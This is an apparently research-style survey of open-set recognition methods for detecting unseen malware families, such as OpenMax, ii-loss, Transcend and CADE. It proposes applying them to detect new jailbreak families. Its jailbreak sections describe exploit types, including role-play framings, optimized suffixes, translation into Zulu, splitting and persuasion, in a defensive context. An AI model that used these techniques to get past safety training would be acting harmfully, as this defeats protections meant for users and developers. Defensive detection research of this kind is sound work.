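# Open-set recognition of unseen malware families as a model for detecting new families of jailbreaks

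## What is open-set recognition, and why would malware and jailbreaks need it?

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Computer-vision researchers formally defined the problem in the early 2010s. Malware analysts took it up because attackers keep writing programs unlike those that classifiers were trained on. Language models face a similar problem because people keep finding new jailbreaks, which are ways to word a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. Researchers have only begun to test whether methods for detecting new malware can also detect new jailbreaks.

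### Malware families and why new ones keep appearing

Malware is software that serves an attacker's harmful purpose, and analysts sort it into families. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) defines a family as variants that come from a common code base or builder (a tool that assembles malware to order). *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, uses a similar criterion, "code overlap" among the variants. For example, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found seven variants of the ransomware FunkSec on customers' machines. All seven were compiled in the first six days of January 2025 and shared one code base in the Rust programming language.

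Most new malicious files are probably variants or copies of something older. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* reports that the company detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, while Google's analysts began tracking only 714 new families that year, up from 632 in 2024. The two companies count different things, but the gap is very large. Attackers reuse working code and change its surface, for instance by packing it (compressing or encrypting the program so that its code is hard to read) or by scrambling the order in which its instructions run. The data a detector receives therefore shifts even when no new family appears, which is called concept drift.

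New families matter despite their small number. Mandiant encountered 224 malware families in its 2025 investigations, and Google had started tracking 126 of them only that year. A classifier last updated at the end of 2024 would have had no correct label for more than half of these families.

More training data does not remove the problem. Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning to Identify Known and Unknown Classes*, point out that nobody can collect samples of every existing family, and that malware authors would keep releasing new ones even if somebody could. Malware has since begun to use language models. Google describes a family named HONESTCUE that calls Gemini to generate code for the next stage of an attack, and Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) covers two strains, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, that use language models to change their behavior mid-attack. It is unclear whether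 such rewriting produces new families or only more variants. A program that generates part of its code afresh fits less neatly into a definition of family based on code overlap.

### Jailbreaks and the defenses against them

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers give it safety training, which teaches it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a response that this training should prevent. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang et al., 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, which defeats the safeguards, and a payload, which is the harmful request. For example, the exploit might be a role-play script that casts the model as a character without rules, and the payload might be a request for a phishing email. One exploit can often be used with many payloads, which is why users share exploits.

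Defenders gather or generate their own attack prompts, called red-team data, to train and test their safeguards. One such safeguard is a guardrail, a separate detector that screens the model's prompts or responses. Piet and colleagues compare guardrails to antivirus software. One reason they give for keeping the detector separate is that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest attacks, while a small detector can be updated much sooner.

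Red-team data often comes already sorted by family. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of how to evaluate jailbreak detectors, uses twelve families. Some append a machine-optimized string of characters to the request, one translates it into Zulu, another breaks it into pieces, and others wrap it in persuasive language. Three of the twelve apply the same persuasion method with different models writing the text, so "family" is a looser label for jailbreaks than for malware. Researchers have no settled rule for separating one jailbreak family from another.

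Malware and jailbreak detectors both become less effective over time. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of real prompts. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

### Why a closed-set classifier fails on a new family

A closed-set classifier must assign every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A small example shows what happens when the right answer is missing from the list. Suppose a classifier turns each program into a point on a plane (its representation), and the centers of three known families lie at (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10). The classifier computes the squared distance *d*² from a new sample to each center and converts the three distances to probabilities with the softmax function:

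p(family k) = exp(−d²ₖ) / [exp(−d²₁) + exp(−d²₂) + exp(−d²₃)]

Now a sample from a new family arrives at (30,0). It is 20 units from the nearest center, twice the distance between the centers of the first and second families. Its squared distances to the three centers are 900, 400 and 1,000, so the second family gets probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵⁰⁰ + e⁻⁶⁰⁰), which is within 10⁻²¹⁷ of 1.

Rejecting any sample whose top probability is too low does not solve the problem in this example. A member of the second family at (11,0), one unit from the family's center, gets a probability about 10⁻⁵² below 1. The stranger's probability is even closer to 1, so any cut-off that keeps the member also keeps the stranger. For a sample at (x,0), the log of the ratio between the second family's probability and the first's is 20x − 100, which grows without limit as x increases.

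This happens because softmax only compares the known families with one another. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so an input far from every center still gets a probability near 1 for one family if it is much closer to that family's center than to the others. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) made this objection to classifiers that apply softmax to distances from class means. The probability of membership ought to fall as an input moves away from all known data, but in those classifiers it did not. Unlike the example with three points on a plane, real neural networks are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hassen and Chan built their malware detector on that expectation, but it is an empirical tendency that the softmax formula does not guarantee.

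### The extra class and open-space risk

Open-set recognition lets a classifier with K known classes choose among K+1, where the extra class means "none of these." *Open Set Face Forgery Detection via Dual-Level Evidence Collection* (2025), which applies the idea to faked face images, uses this wording for categories of forgery missing from the training data. Developers have no training examples of the unseen families in the extra class, so they have to derive its boundary from where the known families are.

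Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned that into a quantity to minimize. They call the region far from all known samples open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known label there. Let f(x) equal 1 wherever the classifier assigns x to a given class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, and S a large ball that holds both O and the training samples of the class. Open-space risk is then

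R(f) = ∫ₒ f(x) dx / ∫ₛ f(x) dx

or, in words, the share of the territory labeled with the class that lies far from any evidence for it.

The three families illustrate how large this number can be. In this example, S is a disc of radius 100 around the origin, the second family has one training sample at its center, and any point within 3 units of a training sample counts as near. The closed-set classifier assigns the second family every point closer to its center than to the other two, about 11,270 square units of the disc. Only 28 square units are near the training sample, so the open-space risk is about 99.7%. If the classifier instead accepts only samples within 4 units of the center (the simplest of several distance-based rules), the area shrinks to 50 square units and the risk falls to 44%. A cut-off of 3 units reduces the risk to zero.

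Reducing open-space risk to zero is not always best, because a new variant 3.5 units from the center would then be classed as an unknown family. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize a weighted sum of open-space risk and error on the training data. Bendale and Boult prove that a suitable threshold can bring the risk to zero for a broad class of distance-based scores, but warn that such a threshold may leave a classifier with little or no ability to generalize.

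Scheirer and colleagues also proposed measuring how open a problem is as 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)), where the target classes are those the system has to identify. A classifier trained to identify six families and tested on nine has an openness of about 11%. A closed-set test has an openness of zero, however hard it is.

### Two neighboring tasks

Anomaly detection also looks for inputs that do not fit, but it treats everything normal as a single class. Hassen and Chan point out that an anomaly detector therefore does not learn to tell the normal classes apart, as an open-set recognizer does, and that it usually assumes anomalies are rare, which may not be true of unseen malware. For jailbreaks, the normal class is typically harmless prompts. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), for example, describes a detector called FrameShield that builds a reference space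 from benign prompts and looks for departures from it. Such a detector can catch a jailbreak, but its score does not show whether the exploit is a well-known one.

Attack detection classifies inputs as malicious or benign, so a detector can be tested on novel attacks without being tested on whether it recognizes them as novel. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removes one whole type of jailbreak from the training data, trains a classifier on the rest, and tests it on the removed type. The classifier succeeds if it labels those prompts as jailbreaks, but it has no output for "a jailbreak of a kind absent from training." A perfect result would show that the new type resembles the old ones closely enough for the classifier to catch it too.

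### Malicious and new are separate questions

An input can be malicious or harmless, and either kind can be known or new, which gives four combinations. The table's malicious examples come from two news reports. *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (The Hacker News, November 2026) covered a new variant of the established CoffeeLoader family that uses the graphics processor to decrypt itself. *New SLEEPWALKER Backdoor Waits for One Crafted Packet* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described a Windows backdoor that stays dormant until it receives a specially crafted network packet. The harmless examples are hypothetical. The table's last column assumes a classifier trained only on malware families, including CoffeeLoader.

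| Input | Malicious? | New? | Correct output of an attack detector | Correct output of an open-set family classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new CoffeeLoader variant | Yes | No | Malicious | CoffeeLoader |
| SLEEPWALKER, when first found | Yes | Yes | Malicious | None of the known families |
| A popular file-compression program | No | No | Benign | None of the known families |
| The first release of an unusual but harmless program | No | Yes | Benign | None of the known families |

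Three of the four rows end in the same rejection. Malware researchers can often ignore this because their experiments begin after somebody has settled the first question. The two collections that Hassen and Chan used contain only malware, so a rejected sample could only come from an unseen family. A chatbot's incoming prompts are mostly harmless, and a classifier that knew only jailbreak families would correctly reject nearly all of them. Adding "benign" as another known class handles the third row but not the fourth, such as when a user pastes in a puzzle written in a notation they invented. To identify a new *jailbreak*, a system must answer both questions.

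### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a system uses an outlier score, which rises as an input gets farther from every known family. Three inputs from unseen families score 9, 6 and 3, and two from known families score 5 and 1. The system should flag the three inputs from unseen families, which are called the positives.

With the threshold at 4, the system flags the inputs that scored 9, 6 and 5. It misses one of the three positives, a false negative rate of 33%, and wrongly flags one of the two known inputs, a false positive rate of 50%. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches all three positives and leaves the false positive rate at 50%. Raising it to 5.5 removes the false positive but again misses the input that scored 3.

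AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The example has six positive-negative pairs, and the positive scores higher in all but one, where it scores 3 and the negative scores 5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

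All three figures depend on what counts as a positive. Hassen and Chan treat the known families as positives, so a false positive in their results is an unseen family mistaken for a known one. The example above would count that as a false negative. An AUROC for separating malicious from benign samples doesn't measure how well a detector separates new families from known ones, even when it uses the same scores for both.

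### The proposal

The idea under test is to treat jailbreak families as analysts treat malware families. A defender sorts red-team data by exploit, trains a classifier on those families and on benign prompts, and flags any attack that fits none of them. Unlike a plain "malicious" verdict, the flag would separate possible new families from known ones. In Bendale and Boult's scheme, people then label the flagged inputs and the classifier learns them as new classes, so that the next attack of the same kind belongs to a known class. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), the closest existing test, assumes that developers already know how to defend against known sources of attack. It measures how many previously successful attacks from a new source a monitor can stop when added to an unchanged guardrail.

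For open-set recognition to detect new jailbreak families, the representation must place prompts that share an exploit close together, whatever their payload, and place prompts that use a new exploit away from both the known families and harmless prompts. Malware analysts can expect such clusters because members of a family share code, but two jailbreaks that use the same exploit may have hardly any words in common.

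## How does a malware classifier reject a family it was never trained on?

Most malware classifiers that can reject a sample use a neural network to turn it into a representation, then reject it if that representation lies too far from every known family. Published methods differ in how they train the network, how they measure the distance, and whether they use the same threshold for all families.

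To compare them, suppose again that three known families have their centers at (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10), and that each has five training samples, at distances of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 from its center. A useful rule should accept a new sample A at (12,1), which is about 2.24 units from the second family's center and so within the range of that family's own samples. It should reject a new sample B at (10,6), which is 6 units from the same center, twice as far as any known member, and more than 10 units from the other two centers. Softmax on the squared distances would assign both samples to the second family, and B's probability would be only about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ short of 1.

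### OpenMax: an extra class for a finished network

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, which *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2023) describes as the first deep-network approach to open-set recognition. OpenMax leaves the network's training unchanged and replaces only the final softmax step. The input to that step, which Bendale and Boult call the activation vector, has one number per known class. They expected each class to have a typical pattern of numbers. A photo of a hammerhead shark, for instance, should also raise the numbers for other sharks and large fish, so an image that raises only the hammerhead's number is suspicious.

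Calibration begins once training is over. For each class, the method averages the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly, and measures how far each of those examples lies from the average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. Only the largest distances matter here, because the aim is to learn how far out a genuine member can lie. The fitted curve gives the probability that an input at distance d from the class average is an outlier:

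F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where τ shifts the curve, λ stretches it and κ sets its shape.

For a new input, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest activations and moves part of each activation to an extra "unknown" class. The class ranked i-th loses the share

(1 − i/10) × F(d)

so the top class can lose up to 90%. Softmax then runs over all the known classes plus the unknown one. The system rejects the input if the unknown class wins, or if the winner's probability falls below a separate threshold. Suppose the top class has an activation of 10 and the rest are near zero. If F is 0.95, then 8.55 units move to the unknown class, which wins. If F is 0.1, only 0.9 units move and the known class keeps its lead. (The published algorithm has the exponential term in place of F. This is apparently a misprint, since it would penalize the inputs closest to the class average.)

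Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 came from the 1,000 categories the network had learned, 15,000 came from other categories, and 15,000 were "fooling" images, which people cannot recognize but ordinary networks label with near certainty. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of about 4.3% of the test set. OpenMax did need some examples from outside the known categories, which Bendale and Boult suggest using to tune its settings.

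Bendale and Boult also proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but they measured that risk among activation vectors, so the proof covers only inputs that the network places far from the class averages. They expected OpenMax to miss a new class that the network places close to a known one, such as a new kind of shark. This is a serious limitation for malware, because different families often use similar techniques.

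The network's training also does not produce the distances that OpenMax later relies on. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for the correct class. This loss is small whenever the correct activation is well ahead of the others, even if the sample lies far from the rest of its class. Take two members of the first class with activation vectors (5,0,0) and (50,0,0). Their losses are about 0.013 and practically zero, so training does little to move either one. Their average is (27.5,0,0), which is 22.5 units from both. A sample from an unseen family at (27.5,15,0) is only 15 units from that average, closer than either member.

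*Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition* (Hassen and Chan, 2018) made this objection and added that OpenMax measures distance with a function that was not used in training. As a result, in their tests on Android malware, samples from small families landed far from their own family's average, and OpenMax rejected them as unknown. Hassen and Chan still used distances but changed the training. The method of Lyu and colleagues models the activation vectors directly, without class averages or distances.

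### ii-loss: training the network to produce useful distances

Hassen and Chan wanted members of a family to lie close together and different families to lie far apart, so they wrote both aims into the loss. Let z be a sample's representation, μ the mean of its family's representations, and N the number of training samples. Then

spread within families = (1/N) × the sum of ‖z − μ‖² over all training samples

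separation between families = the smallest ‖μₘ − μₙ‖² over all pairs of families

ii-loss = spread − separation

In the two-dimensional example, the average squared distance from a center is 4.5 and the two closest pairs of centers are each 10 units apart, so the ii-loss is 4.5 − 10² = −95.5. Training would lower it further by moving samples closer to their family's center or by moving the closest centers apart. Hassen and Chan used the smallest separation because an average could be large even when two families overlapped, if another pair was very far apart. They also found it essential to normalize the layer's output (using batch normalization), because otherwise the network could keep reducing the loss by making all distances larger.

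After training, the outlier score of a new sample is its squared distance to the nearest family mean:

outlier score = the smallest ‖z − μⱼ‖² over all known families j

Hassen and Chan set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training samples' scores, assuming that 1% of the training data was noise. With only 15 samples in the example, the threshold is practically the largest score, 3² = 9. The classifier accepts sample A, which scores 5, and assigns it to the second family. It rejects sample B, which scores 36.

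This threshold requires no samples from unseen families, but it only fixes the share of *training* samples that would count as outliers, at about 1%. New samples from the same families may exceed it more often, because they weren't among the samples that training pulled toward the means. The threshold also doesn't indicate how many unseen families will fall below it.

Hassen and Chan tested the method on 10,260 Windows samples from a Microsoft competition and 986 Android samples, with nine families in each collection. They represented each program by its call graph, a record of which functions call which others. They trained on six randomly chosen families, withheld the other three, and averaged 30 runs over three such selections. The results count samples from unseen families as positives. The table compares ii-loss with cross-entropy, using the same outlier score for both. The last column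 shows the average share of unseen-family samples caught at low false positive rates, calculated from their measurements. Random guessing would catch 5%.

| Data | Training loss | AUROC | Average share caught at false positive rates up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cross-entropy | 0.914 | 53% |
| Microsoft | ii-loss | 0.939 | 62% |
| Android | Cross-entropy | 0.776 | 7% |
| Android | ii-loss | 0.856 | 30% |

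The last column is more informative than AUROC for a defender who can tolerate few false alarms. On the Android data, the cross-entropy network has a passable AUROC but is barely better than guessing at low false-alarm rates, where ii-loss also misses most unseen samples. AUROC on the Android data also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 for both losses, perhaps because some withheld families are much harder to detect than others.

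OpenMax has no separate outlier score, so Hassen and Chan compared it with the ii-loss networks by how well each assigned samples to the six known families and the unknown class. The ii-loss networks did significantly better than OpenMax on both malware collections and on a set of handwritten digits. They were also nearly as accurate on known families as networks trained with cross-entropy. With all nine Android families in the training set, ii-loss classified 92.7% of samples correctly and cross-entropy 93.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

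### Transcend and Transcendent: how unusual is this sample for its class?

A raw distance from the center of a class means little without knowing how far genuine members usually lie from it. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with conformal p-values, which compare a new sample with earlier members of a class. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains why the method works and introduces a faster version called Transcendent. Both methods leave the original classifier unchanged and evaluate its predictions separately.

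The calculation starts from a nonconformity measure, which is any number that grows as a sample looks less like the earlier members of a class. Distance from the class center is a simple choice. The p-value is then the share of earlier members that look at least as unusual as the new sample:

p = (number of members with a nonconformity score at least as high as the new sample's) / (number of members)

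In the example, the second family's members lie 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 units from the center. Sample A lies at 2.24, and two of the five members are at least that far out, so its p-value is 2/5 = 0.4. No member lies as far out as sample B, so B's p-value is 0 for this family, and it is also 0 for the other two. A real system would calculate these values from calibration samples kept out of training, so that all the samples being compared are new to the model.

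If a new sample comes from the same source as the calibration samples, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so a p-value threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of genuine members. This holds whatever the shape of the family's distribution, whereas OpenMax depends on a Weibull curve fitting well. However, the p-values are coarse. With five members, the lowest p-value above 0 is 0.2, and a sample just outside the family gets the same 0 as one a thousand units away.

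The idea comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs every label whose p-value exceeds some level ε. This set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − ε, assuming that the order in which samples arrive carries no information and that every sample belongs to a known class. Sometimes no label has a high enough p-value and the set is empty, even though the second assumption implies that one of the labels is correct. Barbero and colleagues interpret a very low p-value as a sign that an assumption has failed, as happens when a new family appears.

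Transcendent uses a narrower rule in practice. It considers only the p-value for the predicted class, called credibility, and rejects the prediction if this is below the class's threshold. A rejected sample therefore fits its predicted label badly, but it might still fit another known family well, so anybody who wants to detect new families should check that the p-values are low for every known family.

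Barbero and colleagues searched for thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged samples that should have been flagged) and recall (the share of samples that should have been flagged that the system did flag). They also cut the computing time. The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training sample, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their quickest version, which sets aside a single calibration set, took 11.5 hours.

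The Transcendent evaluation used a classifier trained on about a year of Android apps and tested on the next four years. Without rejection, the classifier's average F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how the training data was split. On the predictions that Transcendent accepted, it was between 0.76 and 0.95. Rejecting predictions based on the classifier's own probabilities gave only 0.39 to 0.53. Transcendent therefore caught many of the classifier's mistakes, but the task was to separate malware from benign apps, and no families were withheld from training. *MDENet* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did test unseen families, with less encouraging results. In its test with several malware families, the original Transcend assigned 509 of 751 unseen samples to known families.

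### CADE: learning from pairs and adjusting for each family

Yang, Guo and colleagues, in *CADE*, argued that Transcend depends too heavily on a good measure of dissimilarity, which is hard to choose by hand when each program has a thousand or more features. Like Hassen and Chan, they trained a network to provide one. CADE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input x into a short representation and then tries to reconstruct it as x̂. Its loss has a second, "contrastive" part, which compares pairs of training samples:

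loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average of [(1 − y) × d² + y × max(0, m − d)²]

Here d is the distance between the two representations, y is 0 if the samples come from the same family and 1 otherwise, m is a margin, and λ sets the weight of the second part. With a margin of 10, two samples from the same family that lie 4 units apart add 4² = 16 to the contrastive part. Two samples from different families add (10 − 4)² = 36 at that distance, and nothing if they are 10 or more units apart. Training therefore pulls samples from the same family together and pushes different families at least m apart.

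The detection rule takes into account that some families are more compact than others. For each family, it computes the median distance of members from the center. It then finds how much each member's distance differs from that median, and takes the median of those differences, multiplied by a constant. The result is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. A new sample's score for family i is

Aᵢ = |dᵢ − median distanceᵢ| / MADᵢ

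where dᵢ is its distance from the family's center. CADE flags the sample if its lowest score over all families is above 3.5, a conventional cut-off that Yang and colleagues adopted rather than derived.

In the example, the median distance is 2. The five members differ from it by 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the MAD is 0.5 if the constant is 1. Sample A scores 0.24/0.5, or about 0.5, for the second family, so CADE accepts it. Sample B scores (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8 for that family and higher for the others, so CADE flags it. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a sample exactly on the second family's center would score |0 − 2|/0.5 = 4, and CADE would flag it for being too close. This probably does little harm, because CADE ranks flagged samples by distance from the nearest center and an analyst would see that one last.

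It is unclear whether each family needs its own threshold. Yang and colleagues assumed that it does because families differ in how tightly they cluster, but Hassen and Chan tried separate thresholds with ii-loss and consistently got better results from a single one. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that a median based on few samples is unreliable. Rare families may therefore gain the least from having their own thresholds.

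Yang and colleagues first tested CADE on 3,317 Android samples from eight families, withholding each family in turn. They computed precision and recall for an analyst working down the ranked list. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend and 0.72 for an autoencoder without the contrastive part. The comparison with the plain autoencoder is good evidence that family labels improve the distances. CADE also averaged 0.96 on network attacks.

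The comparison with Transcend is weaker evidence against conformal p-values because Yang and colleagues used the negative of the softmax probability as the nonconformity measure. They adapted Transcend to flag samples whose p-values were near zero for every family, which suits the task, but this measure has the same flaw as closed-set classifiers. A stranger at (30,0) has a higher softmax probability for the second family than any of the family's own members. Its p-value for that family would be 1, the highest possible, so Transcend would not flag it. Yang and colleagues could have calculated p-values from CADE's own distances instead.

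They then tested CADE on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, using 20,613 samples from 395 families collected between August 2019 and February 2020. They trained CADE on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families from the first four and a half months and tested it on everything that arrived in the following month.

| Known families | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
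| 5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 161 of 165 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 153 of 160 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 140 of 155 |

This is a much more realistic test than withholding one family out of eight, and an F1 of 0.95 against 160 unseen families is a strong result. But performance fell as the number of known families grew, nearly all of it in recall. Yang and colleagues explain that some new variants of known families landed even farther out than samples from unseen families, so no single distance cut-off can catch the unseen families without also flagging those variants. Similarly, in the Android test, catching every sample of the withheld FakeInstaller family lowered precision to 82%, because CADE also flagged variants of two known families that had few early samples to learn from. Yang and colleagues also tested only up to fifteen known families, a small number, because the remaining families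 had too few samples to train an accurate classifier.

### When known and unseen families overlap

Thresholds work best when there is empty space between known and unseen families. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) found much less of it in malware than in images. In *CNS-Net*, they plotted the features of 100 malware families and saw many overlaps. They argue that these overlaps tend to make a classifier trained only on known families overconfident about unseen ones, and that it needs training on samples close to the boundary.

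CNS-Net generates those samples with a network trained to produce artificial feature vectors that resemble real malware but that the classifier cannot assign to any known family. The classifier meanwhile learns to spread its probability evenly over the known families when it receives one of these vectors. At test time, it rejects any sample whose top probability is below a threshold. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) had already combined OpenMax with artificial unknowns, and CNS-Net's contribution is to keep them close to the known families.

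Guo and colleagues trained CNS-Net on 80 of the 100 families and tested it on both those families and the other 20. They scored it by averaging the share of known-family samples it accepted and the share of unseen-family samples it rejected, so chance is 50%. CNS-Net reached 86.2% and OpenMax 70.6%. The same classifier without artificial samples reached 71.4%, which suggests that those samples account for most of CNS-Net's advantage. But they can only help with the kinds of novelty the generator produces, and in the researchers' plots the artificial families overlapped only partly with the real unseen ones.

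Another way to handle overlap is to describe each program more fully, because families that look alike in one respect may differ in another. MDENet turns numerical features, such as how often each byte value occurs, into a small image. It turns the names of the libraries and functions a program uses into a sentence for a language model, and then merges the two representations. The classifier picks the most likely family and rejects the sample if it lies farther from that family's center than the family's most distant training sample. A single stray training sample could make this threshold very loose.

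On an expanded version of the same 100-family collection, Guo and colleagues measured 90.4% for MDENet with both numerical and text features. The numerical features alone gave 87.4%, and the text alone gave 56.9%, not far above chance. Adding text to the numerical features gained a modest three points. Better features reduce the overlap but don't remove it.

### What all the rules depend on

Suppose a sample from an unseen family lands at (11,1) in the example, about 1.41 units from the second family's center. Its squared distance is 2, well below the ii-loss threshold of 9. Four of the five known members lie farther out, so its p-value is 0.8. Its MAD score is about 1.2, far below 3.5. All three rules accept it, and by squared distance and p-value it is a more typical member of the second family than sample A, which could actually belong there. A distance or p-value threshold strict enough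 to reject this sample would also reject four of the family's five known members, and a MAD cut-off strict enough to reject it would also reject two of them.

A network can easily map a new family to the same place as a known one, because training it to separate known families does not reward it for keeping information that doesn't help with that task. If the known families differ mainly in how they encrypt files, the network can tell them apart by encryption alone and discard information about how each program communicates with its operator. A new family that borrows one of the encryption routines but communicates in an entirely new way would then be mapped to the same place as a known family. CADE's reconstruction term encourages the network to keep some of this other information, but on the Android data the network had to compress 1,340 features into seven numbers, so it could not keep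 everything.

Hassen and Chan found that most unknown digits in their image test landed in the gaps between the known ones, and the malware results suggest that unseen families often do the same, but these findings come from particular datasets. The rejection rules all need unseen families to land far from every known one, and training does not guarantee that they will. The ii-loss and the contrastive loss contain only terms for known families, and CNS-Net adds only artificial examples of unknown ones.

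## What does an invariant representation of code ignore?

An invariant representation ignores changes to a program that should not affect which family it belongs to. Malware detectors need this because they can recognize an unseen family only if variants of known families stay close to other members of their own family. In CADE's test on Windows malware, some variants did not stay close to their own family.

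*Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (2023) gives a formal definition. Let f be the function that turns a program x into its representation, and let T be a way of transforming programs. Then f is invariant to a set of transformations if

f(Tx) = f(x) for every program x and every transformation T in the set

The definition also requires the set of transformations to be a group. This means that applying two of them in a row has the same effect as applying one in the set, that the set includes doing nothing, and that for every transformation the set contains one that undoes it. Renumbering a program's functions meets these conditions, but deleting a function does not, because the remaining program may not contain enough information to restore it.

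A function that turned every program into 0 would be invariant to every change but useless for classification. In *Representation Learning for Open Set Recognition and Novel Category Discovery*, Jia (2022) therefore looks for invariant features that still contain the information needed to reconstruct the original input. A family detector should ignore the changes that malware authors make within a family, but not any that turn one family into another.

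### The function call graph

Attackers can change a program's bytes without changing how its parts work together. *Malware Classification based on Call Graph Clustering* (Kinable and Kostakis, 2010) uses call graphs to ignore some of this variation and reveal structural similarities between samples. Comparing graphs directly is slow, so *Scalable Function Call Graph-based Malware Classification* (Hassen and Chan, 2017) introduces a faster method whose running time grows linearly.

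Their system starts with a disassembler, which translates a program's bytes back into instructions. It reduces each function to its sequence of opcodes, the names of the operations, and groups functions by locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar sequences the same value. Each group becomes a vertex of the graph, and each call between functions becomes an edge.

Some changes always disappear in this process. If one variant stores the number 5 in a register and another stores 7 in a different register, both instructions have the opcode "mov", so the two graphs are identical. Other changes disappear only if the hashing puts the altered function in the same group as the original. Instead of hashing, *Classifying Malware Using Function Representations in a Static Call Graph* (2020) trains a network to turn each function into a vector and forms the groups by clustering the vectors.

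A neural network can read the graph as an adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever the function in the row calls the function in the column. But the order of the rows and columns is arbitrary. Suppose a program has three functions, each in its own group, where A calls B and C, and B calls C. In the order A, B, C, its matrix is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
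| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

and in the order C, A, B, it is

| | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If M is the first matrix, the second is PMPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix that reorders the functions. A representation f is invariant to renumbering if f(PMPᵀ) = f(M) for every such P.

The two matrices describe the same graph but differ in four of their nine entries. Removing the call from A to C would produce a different graph but change only one entry of the first matrix. The altered program is therefore closer to the original, measured entry by entry, than the renumbered copy is. Three functions can be ordered in only six ways, but the average graph in the Microsoft collection has about 28 vertices, which can be ordered in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways.

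Simple counts avoid this problem but lose information. For example, A, B and C make 2, 1 and 0 calls, and a sorted list of these numbers is the same for every order of A, B and C. But the list would also be the same if B called A instead of C, even though the graph would be different.

### Training a network to undo the renumbering

In *Representation Learning with Function Call Graph Transformations for Malware Open Set Recognition*, Jia and Chan (2022) kept the whole matrix and used two transformations to train a network to cope with different function orders. FCG-shift shifts the whole order left by a random number of places, and functions that drop off the front rejoin at the end. The second matrix above results from a shift by two places. FCG-random shuffles the functions into any order, including B, A, C, which no shift can produce.

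Their network is an autoencoder that receives a transformed graph and tries to reconstruct the original. Its loss is

loss = ½ × the sum of (x − x̂ₜ)² over all training graphs and four transformed versions of each

where x is the original matrix and x̂ₜ is the reconstruction from version t. All four versions have the same target, so the network can do well by giving them the same representation. After this pre-training, Jia and Chan discard the part of the network that reconstructs the graph and fine-tune the rest on the original graphs and their family labels.

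This encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. The loss measures only reconstruction, so the network can give two versions different representations without penalty if it can turn both back into the right graph. The network is also trained on just four versions of each program. Fine-tuning then uses only the original order, so the network could lose some of the invariance it had learned.

Jia and Chan point out that renumbering loses no information about which functions call which. But if a number refers to the same group of functions in every program, renumbering hides which group is which. The network can then recover the original order only as far as the pattern of calls determines it.

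The evidence that undoing the transformation helps comes from images. Jia compared this autoencoder with one that received the same rotated pictures of clothing but had to reconstruct them still rotated. The AUROC for detecting unseen categories was 0.749 with the rotation undone, 0.739 with it kept, and 0.718 without pre-training. Plots of the representations still showed some information about rotation, but much less than plots from a network trained to predict it.

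For malware, Jia and Chan also replaced the usual percentile threshold with a rule like CADE's, but one that uses the mean and standard deviation of the members' distances instead of the median and MAD. They reject a sample if its lowest score over all families is above 3. In the earlier example, the second family's distances have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so sample A scores 0.3 and is accepted, while sample B scores 5.7 and is rejected. A few outliers in a family affect the standard deviation much more than the MAD.

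### How much did pre-training help?

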